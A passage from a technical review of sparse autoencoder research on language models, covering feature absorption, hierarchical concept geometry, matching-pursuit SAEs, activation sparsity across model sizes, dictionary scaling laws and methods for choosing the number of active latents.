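so the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement.

In this arrangement, the vectors for nested concepts overlap heavily. If the parent vector and the refinements are equally long and all perpendicular to one another, "mammal" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "bird". Park and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have trouble separating such vectors, and that vectors for parents and refinements would be easier to separate and just as interpretable. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, $f_0$ is a parent and $f_1$ a refinement, and the absorbing latent's direction, $f_0 + f_1$, is what Park and colleagues would call the vector for the child. The absorbing latent therefore has a sensible meaning, but the parent's latent is misleading because it no longer covers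 all of its concept.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words projected onto it about as strongly as the theory predicts, while random words had projections near zero. Adding the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "plant" shifted the model's scores towards animal words by 5.1 on average, but changed the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. Individual pairs of words varied more, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The difference is added at the model's last step, so the shift is a dot product that doesn't depend on the text. It describes the geometry of the output and gives no evidence about how earlier layers compute.

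*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results arise almost automatically. Using the same code, it finds the same perpendicular pattern for joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposed, for categories made of random objects, and even in an untrained unembedding. Whitening pushes the token vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues also reported that groups of related concepts form polytopes (shapes with one corner per concept). Random groups do too, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape that a few others span.

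The criticism is convincing about the polytopes, but less so about the hierarchy. If the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" were unrelated, they would be perpendicular to each other, and the difference between them would point away from "animal", with a cosine of −0.71 for equal lengths. For that difference to be perpendicular to "animal" instead, the mammal vector must have an animal component. This component may come from the overlap in words, since every mammal word is also used to estimate the animal vector. Park and colleagues tested this by shuffling the token vectors and drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept. The perpendicular pattern persisted for the real vectors but broke down for the shuffled ones, where the cosine was about −0.2. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors in the real model but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. The shared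 parent component therefore seems to be real, even if the perpendicularity is weak evidence.

The hierarchical geometry may arise because words do not occur independently in text, without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart proved that if words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree, the main directions of variation in word embeddings separate the broadest branches first and then progressively finer ones. They found this order in Gemma 2B's unembedding and in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns only from co-occurrence. For a small tree of organisms, an early direction separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

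### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, based a test for SAEs on this geometry. They call a set of directions conditionally orthogonal if any two from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions on the same level may overlap. This condition is stronger than Park and colleagues' result, although Costa and colleagues present it as a paraphrase. Park and colleagues' theorem relates a concept only to its own descendants, whereas conditional orthogonality requires every parent to be perpendicular to every child, related or not. Each level then needs its own subspace, which leaves less room for superposition.

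Their matching-pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual $r$, picks the latent whose direction $d_j$ fits the residual best, subtracts that part, and repeats:

$$r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$$

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to explain something else. A standard encoder selects all its latents in one pass, without adjusting each one for what the others already explain.

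Costa and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children of three of those parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smallest must also work by itself, avoided absorption but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels of the hierarchy and the similarities within each level, and only when those similarities were low or moderate.

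Matching pursuit does not rule out absorption. If its dictionary contained the direction $f_0 + f_1$, the algorithm would select that direction first for an input with both features and finish in one step. The good results probably depend on the budget and the training as well as the selection rule.

On activations from four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions overall, but the latents it used together overlapped less. This lower overlap is likely whatever the model's structure, because once the algorithm has chosen a latent, similar ones can explain little of what remains. On CLIP's joint image and text activations, standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and captions, while the matching-pursuit SAE learned many that responded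 to both. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their SAE is better in general, and they expect it to work less well on data without a hierarchy.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The proof by Chanin and colleagues compares particular solutions for two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty and non-negative latents, and assumes an ideal encoder.

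For a pair of latents, the condition uses the second latent's activations, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and minimum −1. An on/off latent with density $p$ then has the value −1 when off and $(1-p)/p$ when on. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest of these rescaled values on inputs where the first latent is off.

Nested latents fail this test. Whenever a latent for dogs is off, a latent for Labradors is off too, so the only value is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only when another one does.

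The absorbed solution from the earlier example passes the test. Its two latents have densities of 20% and 5%, never fire together, and have directions with a cosine of 0.71. The negative of that cosine, −0.71, lies within both ranges, −1 to 4 and −1 to 19. Splitting also replaces nested latents with mutually exclusive ones. Dorrell treats absorption as a case of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

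Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like that used for training. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed activations from other layers, French or German text, or code. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a certain grammatical latent fired. The test is lenient, since one strong firing of the second latent while the first is inactive can be enough to pass, but the failures on unfamiliar data show that passing isn't guaranteed.

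If trained SAEs come close to this optimum, their latents will look unnested even if the model's features are nested. In that case, the absence of nested latents is not evidence for the toy model's independence assumption, and splitting is not evidence that networks lack general concepts.

The theory also predicts that splitting will continue as long as latents are plentiful. An input that activates two perpendicular latents, each with a strength of 1, has an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent in the direction of that input would have a penalty of 1.41. A wide enough dictionary would therefore replace even perfectly independent features with latents for their combinations. The same reasoning accounts for dense latents in opposite pairs. A variable that varies along a single line gets one latent if it is at its minimum at least half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise.

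### When a parent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. In their account, a single latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. They give each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction that the family shares and $r_i$ is the child's own perpendicular refinement. When $k$ children are active, an SAE can use $k$ latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, or use one latent for $v$ and accept an error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the single parent latent is cheaper when

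$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two active children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. For one active child it is infinite, because both options then use one latent and the parent's latent is less accurate. Children such as "apple" and "pear" normally don't fire on the same token, so usually only one child is active. The theory avoids this case by assuming that children fire independently, so it applies best where an activation contains several children of the same parent at once.

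In synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. That check compared the losses of the two strategies directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs switched strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the refinements.

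For real activations, Zhang and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or below between the predicted threshold and how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. The test failed with a correlation of +0.41, largely because families differed in size. They then developed a measure that compares how well the SAE's directions match the parent with how well they match the children. With family size held constant, this measure's correlations with the predicted threshold were −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. On families they had set aside, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, and random groups of children did not reproduce them.

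The replication on new families makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it supports only part of the formula. The researchers had to use family size in place of the number of active children, and then held family size constant, so the result mainly reflects the effect of $\alpha$, which is how much the members of a family differ from one another. An SAE could well match the parent of a uniform family better than the parent of a varied one even without a threshold.

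### Whether the features or the SAE are at fault

These results may mean that a flat list of independent features is the wrong description of the model, or that the model's features are sound and the problem lies only in the SAE objective.

Absorption doesn't favour either reading. Chanin and colleagues' toy data was a flat list in the sense that matters for superposition theory, because each feature had a fixed direction and the activations were sums of those directions. The SAE still failed, and Dorrell's condition implies that a better encoder would not have prevented the failure.

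Evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE's choice of latents is more useful, and for first letters it favours the view that the error lies in the SAE. A single linear probe recognized words starting with S that the latent missed, and the model relied on the probe's direction when identifying the first letter of "short". One direction would be unlikely to work across words if the model had no general feature for S and only stored the letter separately with each word.

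The case for a hierarchical description rests mostly on geometry and matching pursuit. But the geometry that Park and colleagues propose can also be written as a flat sum, with "animal" as one feature and the refinement for "mammal" as another. These features do not fire independently, but their directions still add. Matching pursuit's better reconstruction could come from its step-by-step encoder rather than from any hierarchy in the activations. One could test this by giving an ordinary dictionary an equally thorough encoder and checking whether matching pursuit still reconstructs better, particularly on nested concepts.

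A flat list would fail if the meaning of a child's direction depended on its parent. A model could use one direction to distinguish Labradors from other dogs and reuse it to distinguish vans from other vehicles, since a token rarely refers to both a dog and a vehicle. The closest candidates so far are the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B, which seem to respond to different things in different texts. An experiment could add a child's direction to activations without the parent. If the model then behaved as though the child were present, or at least responded in the same way whichever parent was present, the flat list would still be adequate.

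Existing interventions don't isolate the refinement in this way. When Zhang and colleagues added parent and child directions to Pythia's activations, each raised the scores of parent-category words by 0.052. We would expect this if the child direction included the parent's, as it does in their model. They propose repeating the experiment with the two components separated.

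## How feature density and number vary with layer and model size

If "animal" and "mammal" are separate features, a model has more features than if it stored only its most specific concepts. Nobody has counted a real model's features either way. Researchers instead measure the share of active neurons and the number of latents an SAE uses, which are easier to observe, and track how these change with depth and model size.

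A model can have many more features without having many more active on each token. Suppose a larger model adds a million features that each fire once in ten million tokens. The average density of its features falls, but an average token activates only 0.1 more features, so interference hardly changes.

If a feature always activates a certain neuron, the feature's density can't exceed the fraction of tokens on which that neuron fires. But a neuron that fires on 5% of tokens could respond to one feature with a density of 5%, or to any of 50 independent features with a density of 0.1% each. It might also not respond to any feature, since a neuron that receives Gaussian noise will fire about 3% of the time if its bias puts the threshold 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

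### Sparse neurons in early transformers

A transformer's feed-forward layers expand each activation vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function, and project the result back. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active neurons in models that use ReLU, where an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In T5-Base, a Google language model, about half of the neurons were active before training and 2.7% (about 83 of the 3,072 in each layer) were active afterward, although the training objective did not reward sparsity. In the first layer, a few neurons were active on around half of all tokens, but 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth.

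Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. Wider feed-forward layers also had a smaller percentage of active neurons, but more active neurons in total.

This sparsity need not come from the data. Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels and still found that, in every layer, fewer than 10% of neurons were active. Sparsity also appeared when they replaced the images with random pixels, which contain no dog heads or edges. They suspect that training causes the sparsity, because the first gradient steps in a simplified network push activations down. Sparse neuron activity is therefore weak evidence that natural features are rare.

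### Current models

Most recent language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their neurons' activations are rarely exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many neurons can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. On each token, they kept just enough of the most strongly activated neurons to account for a fraction $p$ of the layer's total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. Critical sparsity is the largest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original average accuracy on nine tasks.

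The table shows the results for Gemma 3. The last two columns follow from the others and from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept | Neurons kept per residual-stream dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,440 | 3.0 |
| 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,240 | 1.7 |
| 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,690 | 1.2 |
| 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,570 | 1.0 |

As in T5, the share of neurons in use falls as models grow, while the number in use rises. Critical sparsity also rose in Llama 3, from 44% at 1 billion parameters to 52% at 8 billion. The increase was less regular in Qwen2.5, where it was 71% at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the irregularities to differences in how depth and width grow with size.

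Critical sparsity measures tolerance to deletion, so a large model might score well because it has spare neurons, even if those neurons are active. The values also vary by task, and a better way of choosing neurons might allow more deletions.

A few current models have activations that are exactly zero because they use a squared ReLU. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, found that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Neither model had a sparsity objective. They have different architectures, so the gap in sparsity can't be attributed to size.

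Some sparsity comes from a model's design. Qwen3-30B-A3B divides each feed-forward layer into 128 experts and uses eight per token, so at most 6.25% of a layer's neurons can be active for any token, whatever the text.

These studies establish reasonably well that larger models tend to use a smaller share of their neurons, though there are exceptions. This tendency doesn't show that larger models' features are rarer.

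### Models trained to be sparse

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU models with an L1 penalty on their neurons. Without the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 911 active neurons out of 5,632 per layer. A mild penalty reduced this to fewer than 30 with essentially no loss of accuracy on standard tasks. Performance started to decline once fewer than about 0.5% of the neurons (28) were active.

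Each active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, so on an average token, each feed-forward layer of the penalized model adds a combination of about 30 directions chosen from 5,632. A transcoder approximates an ordinary layer's output with a similar sparse combination, but here the model itself computes the combination. This is good evidence that a model of this size can predict text well with sparse updates, but it doesn't show that ordinary models use them, since the unpenalized model used about 30 times as many neurons.

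With the same penalty setting, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 24 in a 2-billion-parameter model. The drop is more notable because the penalty is averaged over all neurons and layers, so each active neuron adds less to it in a larger model. However, the larger model also trained on four times as much text, so the penalty was applied for longer.

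In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. In T5, the first few and last few layers were more active than the middle ones. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, Szatkowski and colleagues found that the earliest and latest layers could lose the most neurons. These studies used different models and measures, and together they don't support any general trend with depth.

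Activity in the penalized model also varied by token. It was by far the highest on the first tokens of a sequence, then fell steeply. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many neurons, while fragments of web links and contractions such as "doesn" activated few. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the model uses more computation where a token is informative or the context is missing.

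By contrast, the intrinsic dimension of activations rises with position in a text. The two findings are compatible because active neurons reflect what one layer adds at a token, while intrinsic dimension reflects everything in the residual stream, including information attention copied from earlier tokens. The number of active neurons is therefore a poor substitute for the number of active features.

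### Comparing latents across layers and models

An SAE's mean feature density is its L0 divided by its width. Researchers usually choose both, so mean density can't show how models differ. McDougall and colleagues used the same L0 targets and range of widths for single-layer SAEs on every size of Gemma 3, so the mean densities of these SAEs can't reveal a trend with model size. *Qwen-Scope* uses wider SAEs for larger models. With $k = 50$, the mean density is 0.15% for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.06% for Qwen3.5-27B. This difference follows entirely from the chosen widths, so it isn't evidence that larger models have rarer features.

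A fairer comparison would hold reconstruction quality constant and measure how many active latents each layer needs. Most published results instead hold L0 constant and report quality. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, using L0 targets of 80 and 160 for every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The SAEs preserved predictions best in the first two layers, markedly worse in the next few, and gradually better through the rest of the network.

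The layers that did worse probably need more latents to reach the same quality. He et al. suggest that the first layers encode simple local features and that the next few mix features more heavily. But the damage from a reconstruction error also depends on how later layers process it, so the pattern doesn't directly measure how many features are active.

However, the SAEs explained a large share of the variance in nearly every layer. Doubling L0 changed that share little but improved predictions, so the number of latents needed in a layer depends on whether quality is measured by reconstruction error or by predictions.

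Massive activations can distort the share of variance explained. If one token in a thousand has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length. An SAE could then score well while reconstructing the other tokens poorly. *Qwen-Scope* removes activations with extreme lengths before training, and reports that they are most common on the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

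Latents may also be more reliable in some layers than in others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed, across several models and layers. Almost all had an average L0 of about 64, but the share of the dictionary that two seeds had in common ranged from about 6% to 71%. At the low end of that range, most latents depend on the seed, so their number and densities are weak evidence about the model.

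The shape of the density distribution is less constrained than its mean. Dense latents become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, but there is no comparable evidence that features as a whole activate more or less often in deeper layers.

### One dictionary for every layer

SAEs trained on different layers have separate dictionaries, so it is hard to tell whether latents from two layers represent the same feature. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers of a model. They expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward.

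They found that a latent was usually active in only one layer for a given token, but that the layer changed from token to token. They measured this by treating the layer in which a latent fires as a random variable and computing its variance. A latent that fires only in layer 3 on some tokens and only in layer 9 on others has zero variance within each token and a large variance across tokens. In Pythia models, the average variance for one latent across tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and this share broadly rose with model size. The variance within a single token was about 1% to 10% of a latent's total.

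TopK selection may make latents look more specific to a layer than the underlying features are. The SAE kept only the 32 largest latents at each layer, so a latent could fall out of the top 32 because a later layer had added something stronger, even if the latent's direction was still present.

The 54% to 88% range also depends on the assumption that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. When Lawson and colleagues transformed each layer's activations to resemble those of the last layer, the share fell to about 40%. They also found, without using an SAE, that the activations of neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models, so one would expect larger models to share more latents between layers.

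If features persist across layers, adding up the latents of single-layer SAEs will count some features several times. When McDougall and colleagues combined single-layer SAEs to initialize multi-layer ones, their first method selected latents from different layers that represented more or less the same concept, so they added a step to avoid picking near-duplicates.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

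If a model had a fixed number of features and each needed one latent, the reconstruction error should stop falling once the dictionary contained them all. The dictionary width at which this happened would be an estimate of the number of features.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports how the error changes with width for SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. For $n$ latents with $k$ active, the fitted law is

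$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

where an error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that depends only on $k$. The law gives these values:

| Number of latents | Error at $k = 32$ | Error at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
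| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At $k = 32$, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents, and the curve has no point at which the dictionary appears complete. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and those didn't show saturation either.

Gao and colleagues found that the share of dead latents in an SAE depends heavily on training. It reached 90% in some of their SAEs, while better initialization and an extra loss term kept it to 7% in their largest. So although most of the latents in the largest Claude SAE were dead, that SAE had not necessarily run out of features to learn.

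The floor in the formula is the value the fitted curve would approach with unlimited latents. No SAE has reached it, so it also doesn't show that a dictionary is complete. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect unstructured noise or some other structure in the activations. It can't be an absolute limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with just one. They note that such a dictionary would be uninteresting because it would contain no structure.

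Wider dictionaries sometimes reconstruct activations less well. For one early attention layer, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 latents explained unusually little of the variance, and they suspect feature splitting and optimization difficulties. A dictionary of 65,000 latents could match one of 16,000 by including the same latents and leaving the rest unused, so when the wider one reconstructs worse, the likely cause is training. Training problems could also create an apparent limit on useful width.

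### Whether larger models have more features

Gao and colleagues found that, at $k = 32$, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAEs grew. This result is solid for that family, and it could be explained if larger models have more features.

A larger model could also need a wider SAE because more features are active on each token, even if its total number of features is the same. Suppose a token activates 64 equally strong features with perpendicular directions. If each latent represents one feature, 32 active latents can explain only half of the variance. To do better, the SAE has to learn latents for combinations of features, and there are far more combinations than features.

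The multi-layer SAEs give a rough idea of how fast the required width grows with model size. Lawson and colleagues also kept 32 latents active, but they made the dictionary 64 times as wide as the residual stream. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, the dictionary grew fourfold and the unexplained variance stayed between 8% and 11%, so growing the dictionary in proportion to the residual stream's width was enough to keep the error about constant. The error doesn't show whether the added latents represent new features or finer divisions of old ones, so Pythia-1.4B may not have four times as many features.

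### Why counting latents doesn't count features

Feature splitting makes the number of latents an overestimate of the number of features. This happens when an SAE divides a manifold among several latents, and also when it learns latents for combinations of independent features, as Dorrell's analysis predicts for wide dictionaries. With a thousand on/off features, pairs alone could add 499,500 latents.

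Missing features, such as the London boroughs that had no latent in the largest Claude SAE, make the number of live latents too low as a count of features. The other error makes it too high. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the number of live latents is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of features.

An SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly while getting both the features and their densities wrong. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction errors were close to the minimum, but together they made only 215 feature matches out of a possible 51,200 (256 per SAE), and their latents were about ten times as dense as the true features. This failure is extreme, and SAEs do much better on some other synthetic data, such as the four independent features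 that Chanin and colleagues used.

A better estimate would count only the latents in a wider SAE that carry information missing from a narrower one, and exclude those that split an existing latent. McDougall and colleagues list both feature splitting and measuring what SAEs miss as open problems.

A model's size doesn't usefully limit the number of features it can represent, because the width needed in Vompa's result grows only with the logarithm of that number. If the number of features active at once stays the same, doubling the width squares the number that fit, so a layer with room for 10,000 features would have room for 100 million at twice the width.

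## Whether activations have a single true sparsity level

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how many are active at once. The corresponding number in an SAE is L0, the number of active latents, which researchers usually choose before training. Many treat this as a free choice between shorter descriptions (lower L0) and better reconstruction (higher L0), with no wrong value. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes sparsity as a restriction, typically to a few dozen active latents, that stops an SAE from merely copying the activation's coordinates. *SynthSAEBench* includes a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a chosen target, so researchers can compare different kinds of SAE fairly.

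*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the main case for the opposing view, that L0 is a fact about the model that researchers can get wrong. The paper calls the average number of features active per input the true L0. On this view, if 200 features are active on an average token, an SAE with an L0 of 50 will learn the wrong directions.

### What happens when L0 is too low

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, which a BatchTopK SAE allows because it fixes only the average L0. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of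 the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, those latents picked up a negative component, and when there was no correlation, they stayed correct.

Negative components could be common in real SAEs because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

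A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature fired on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The SAE learned every feature when its own L0 was 11. When its L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. When its L0 was 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

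They also built an SAE with the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. With about 11 features active and only five latents, the correct SAE has to leave out about six. If a latent also includes small amounts of the features that often occur with its own, it recovers part of what is missing.

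The proof makes this precise. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are active with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ fires. Tilt its direction slightly, from $f_i$ to $(f_i + \varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. The error in these two directions becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

On inputs where feature $j$ is absent or its own latent is active, the tilt adds an error proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

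The proof covers SAEs without biases, in which a positive tilt helps whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. The experiments instead found no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a bias, which could supply the average amount of each feature, so that mixing helped only when features were correlated. If so, a low L0 does damage because features in real data are correlated, and it would do little damage on the toy model's independent features.

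*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had described a similar effect, which it calls feature hedging, where an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges components of correlated features. Hedging comes from the pressure to reconstruct accurately, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure to be sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* treats a low L0 as another cause of hedging, since an SAE with enough latents then cannot use enough of them at once.

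If this is right, the usual way of comparing SAEs is unsound. Researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lowest error at each L0. Below the true L0, they would reject an SAE with the correct features. Correcting L0 late in training may not fix an SAE whose L0 started too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

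The toy data is very different from a language model's activations. Its features are perpendicular, and the average one fires on about a fifth of inputs, which would count as dense in a language model. The result roughly held when the 50 features were compressed into 40 dimensions. The proof requires only that some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, but the size of the incentive depends on how often the features occur together, so it could be small for rare features.

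### Estimating L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows a language model's features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that does not require them. If latents $i$ and $j$ both contain some of a third feature, in amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their directions have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ even when their own features are perpendicular. The average similarity over all pairs of the $N$ latents should therefore rise with mixing:

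$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. On the data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 depends on a penalty, gave the same minimum, and a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stayed low until about 200 and then rose sharply. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier has to identify a labelled concept from a few latents. In both models, performance peaked at about the L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

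An L0 of 200 would still allow superposition. If 200 equally strong features had random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.29 of a feature's own strength, compared with 0.15 for 50 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some of their curves have broad minima, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lies somewhere in a long, shallow stretch above the elbow. In layer 12, the minimum is at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

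An L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most projections of the activations onto the latents' directions were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, a sign of less mixing. But a large group of projections was strong, which suggests that other latents had become worse. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent, and there is no reason to expect it to suit them all.

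The measure also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular on average. Park and colleagues found that related concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, so the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one. A low value also doesn't show that the directions are right, because a dictionary of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017 whatever its L0.

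### Other ways of choosing L0

Like the Bayesian comparison of image models by Berkes and colleagues, several methods for SAEs try to replace the researcher's choice with a criterion. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations and prefer a code that is both accurate and short. For each active latent, the message must include which latent it is and how strong it is. Identifying one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and one out of 16 million takes about 24. A wider dictionary may need fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify.

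Minimizing L0 alone favours extremely wide dictionaries. On images of handwritten digits, minimizing description length instead favoured latents for substantial line segments over latents for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments. This result is sensible, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error, so the method cannot choose between two L0 values.

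Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the activation vector. If the active directions are nearly perpendicular, then

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \approx \sum_i f_i^2$$

The top-AFA SAE adds latents from strongest to weakest until the two lengths are as close as possible, so the number of latents can vary by input. An extra loss term encourages the lengths to match during training.

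Their guarantee for this approximation is too weak to be useful. It gives an upper bound on the sum only if every pair of the $N$ directions overlaps by less than $1/(N-1)$. With the 12,288 latents they used for GPT-2 Small, that limit is about 0.00008, but some pair among 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.035. The approximation is typically much better than the guarantee implies. For equally strong latents with random directions, it would usually be off by about 5%.

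A more serious problem is that the length fixes the sum of squared strengths and leaves the number of latents open. One latent with a strength of 1 contributes as much as 100 latents with a strength of 0.1. In practice, the L0 that top-AFA selected in GPT-2 Small depended on the weight of the extra loss term:

| Weight of the extra loss term | L0 in layer 6 | L0 in layer 7 | L0 in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
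| 1/16 | 2,344 | 2,384 | 2,419 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 2,067 | 2,104 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 1,930 | 1,973 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 1,534 | 1,579 |

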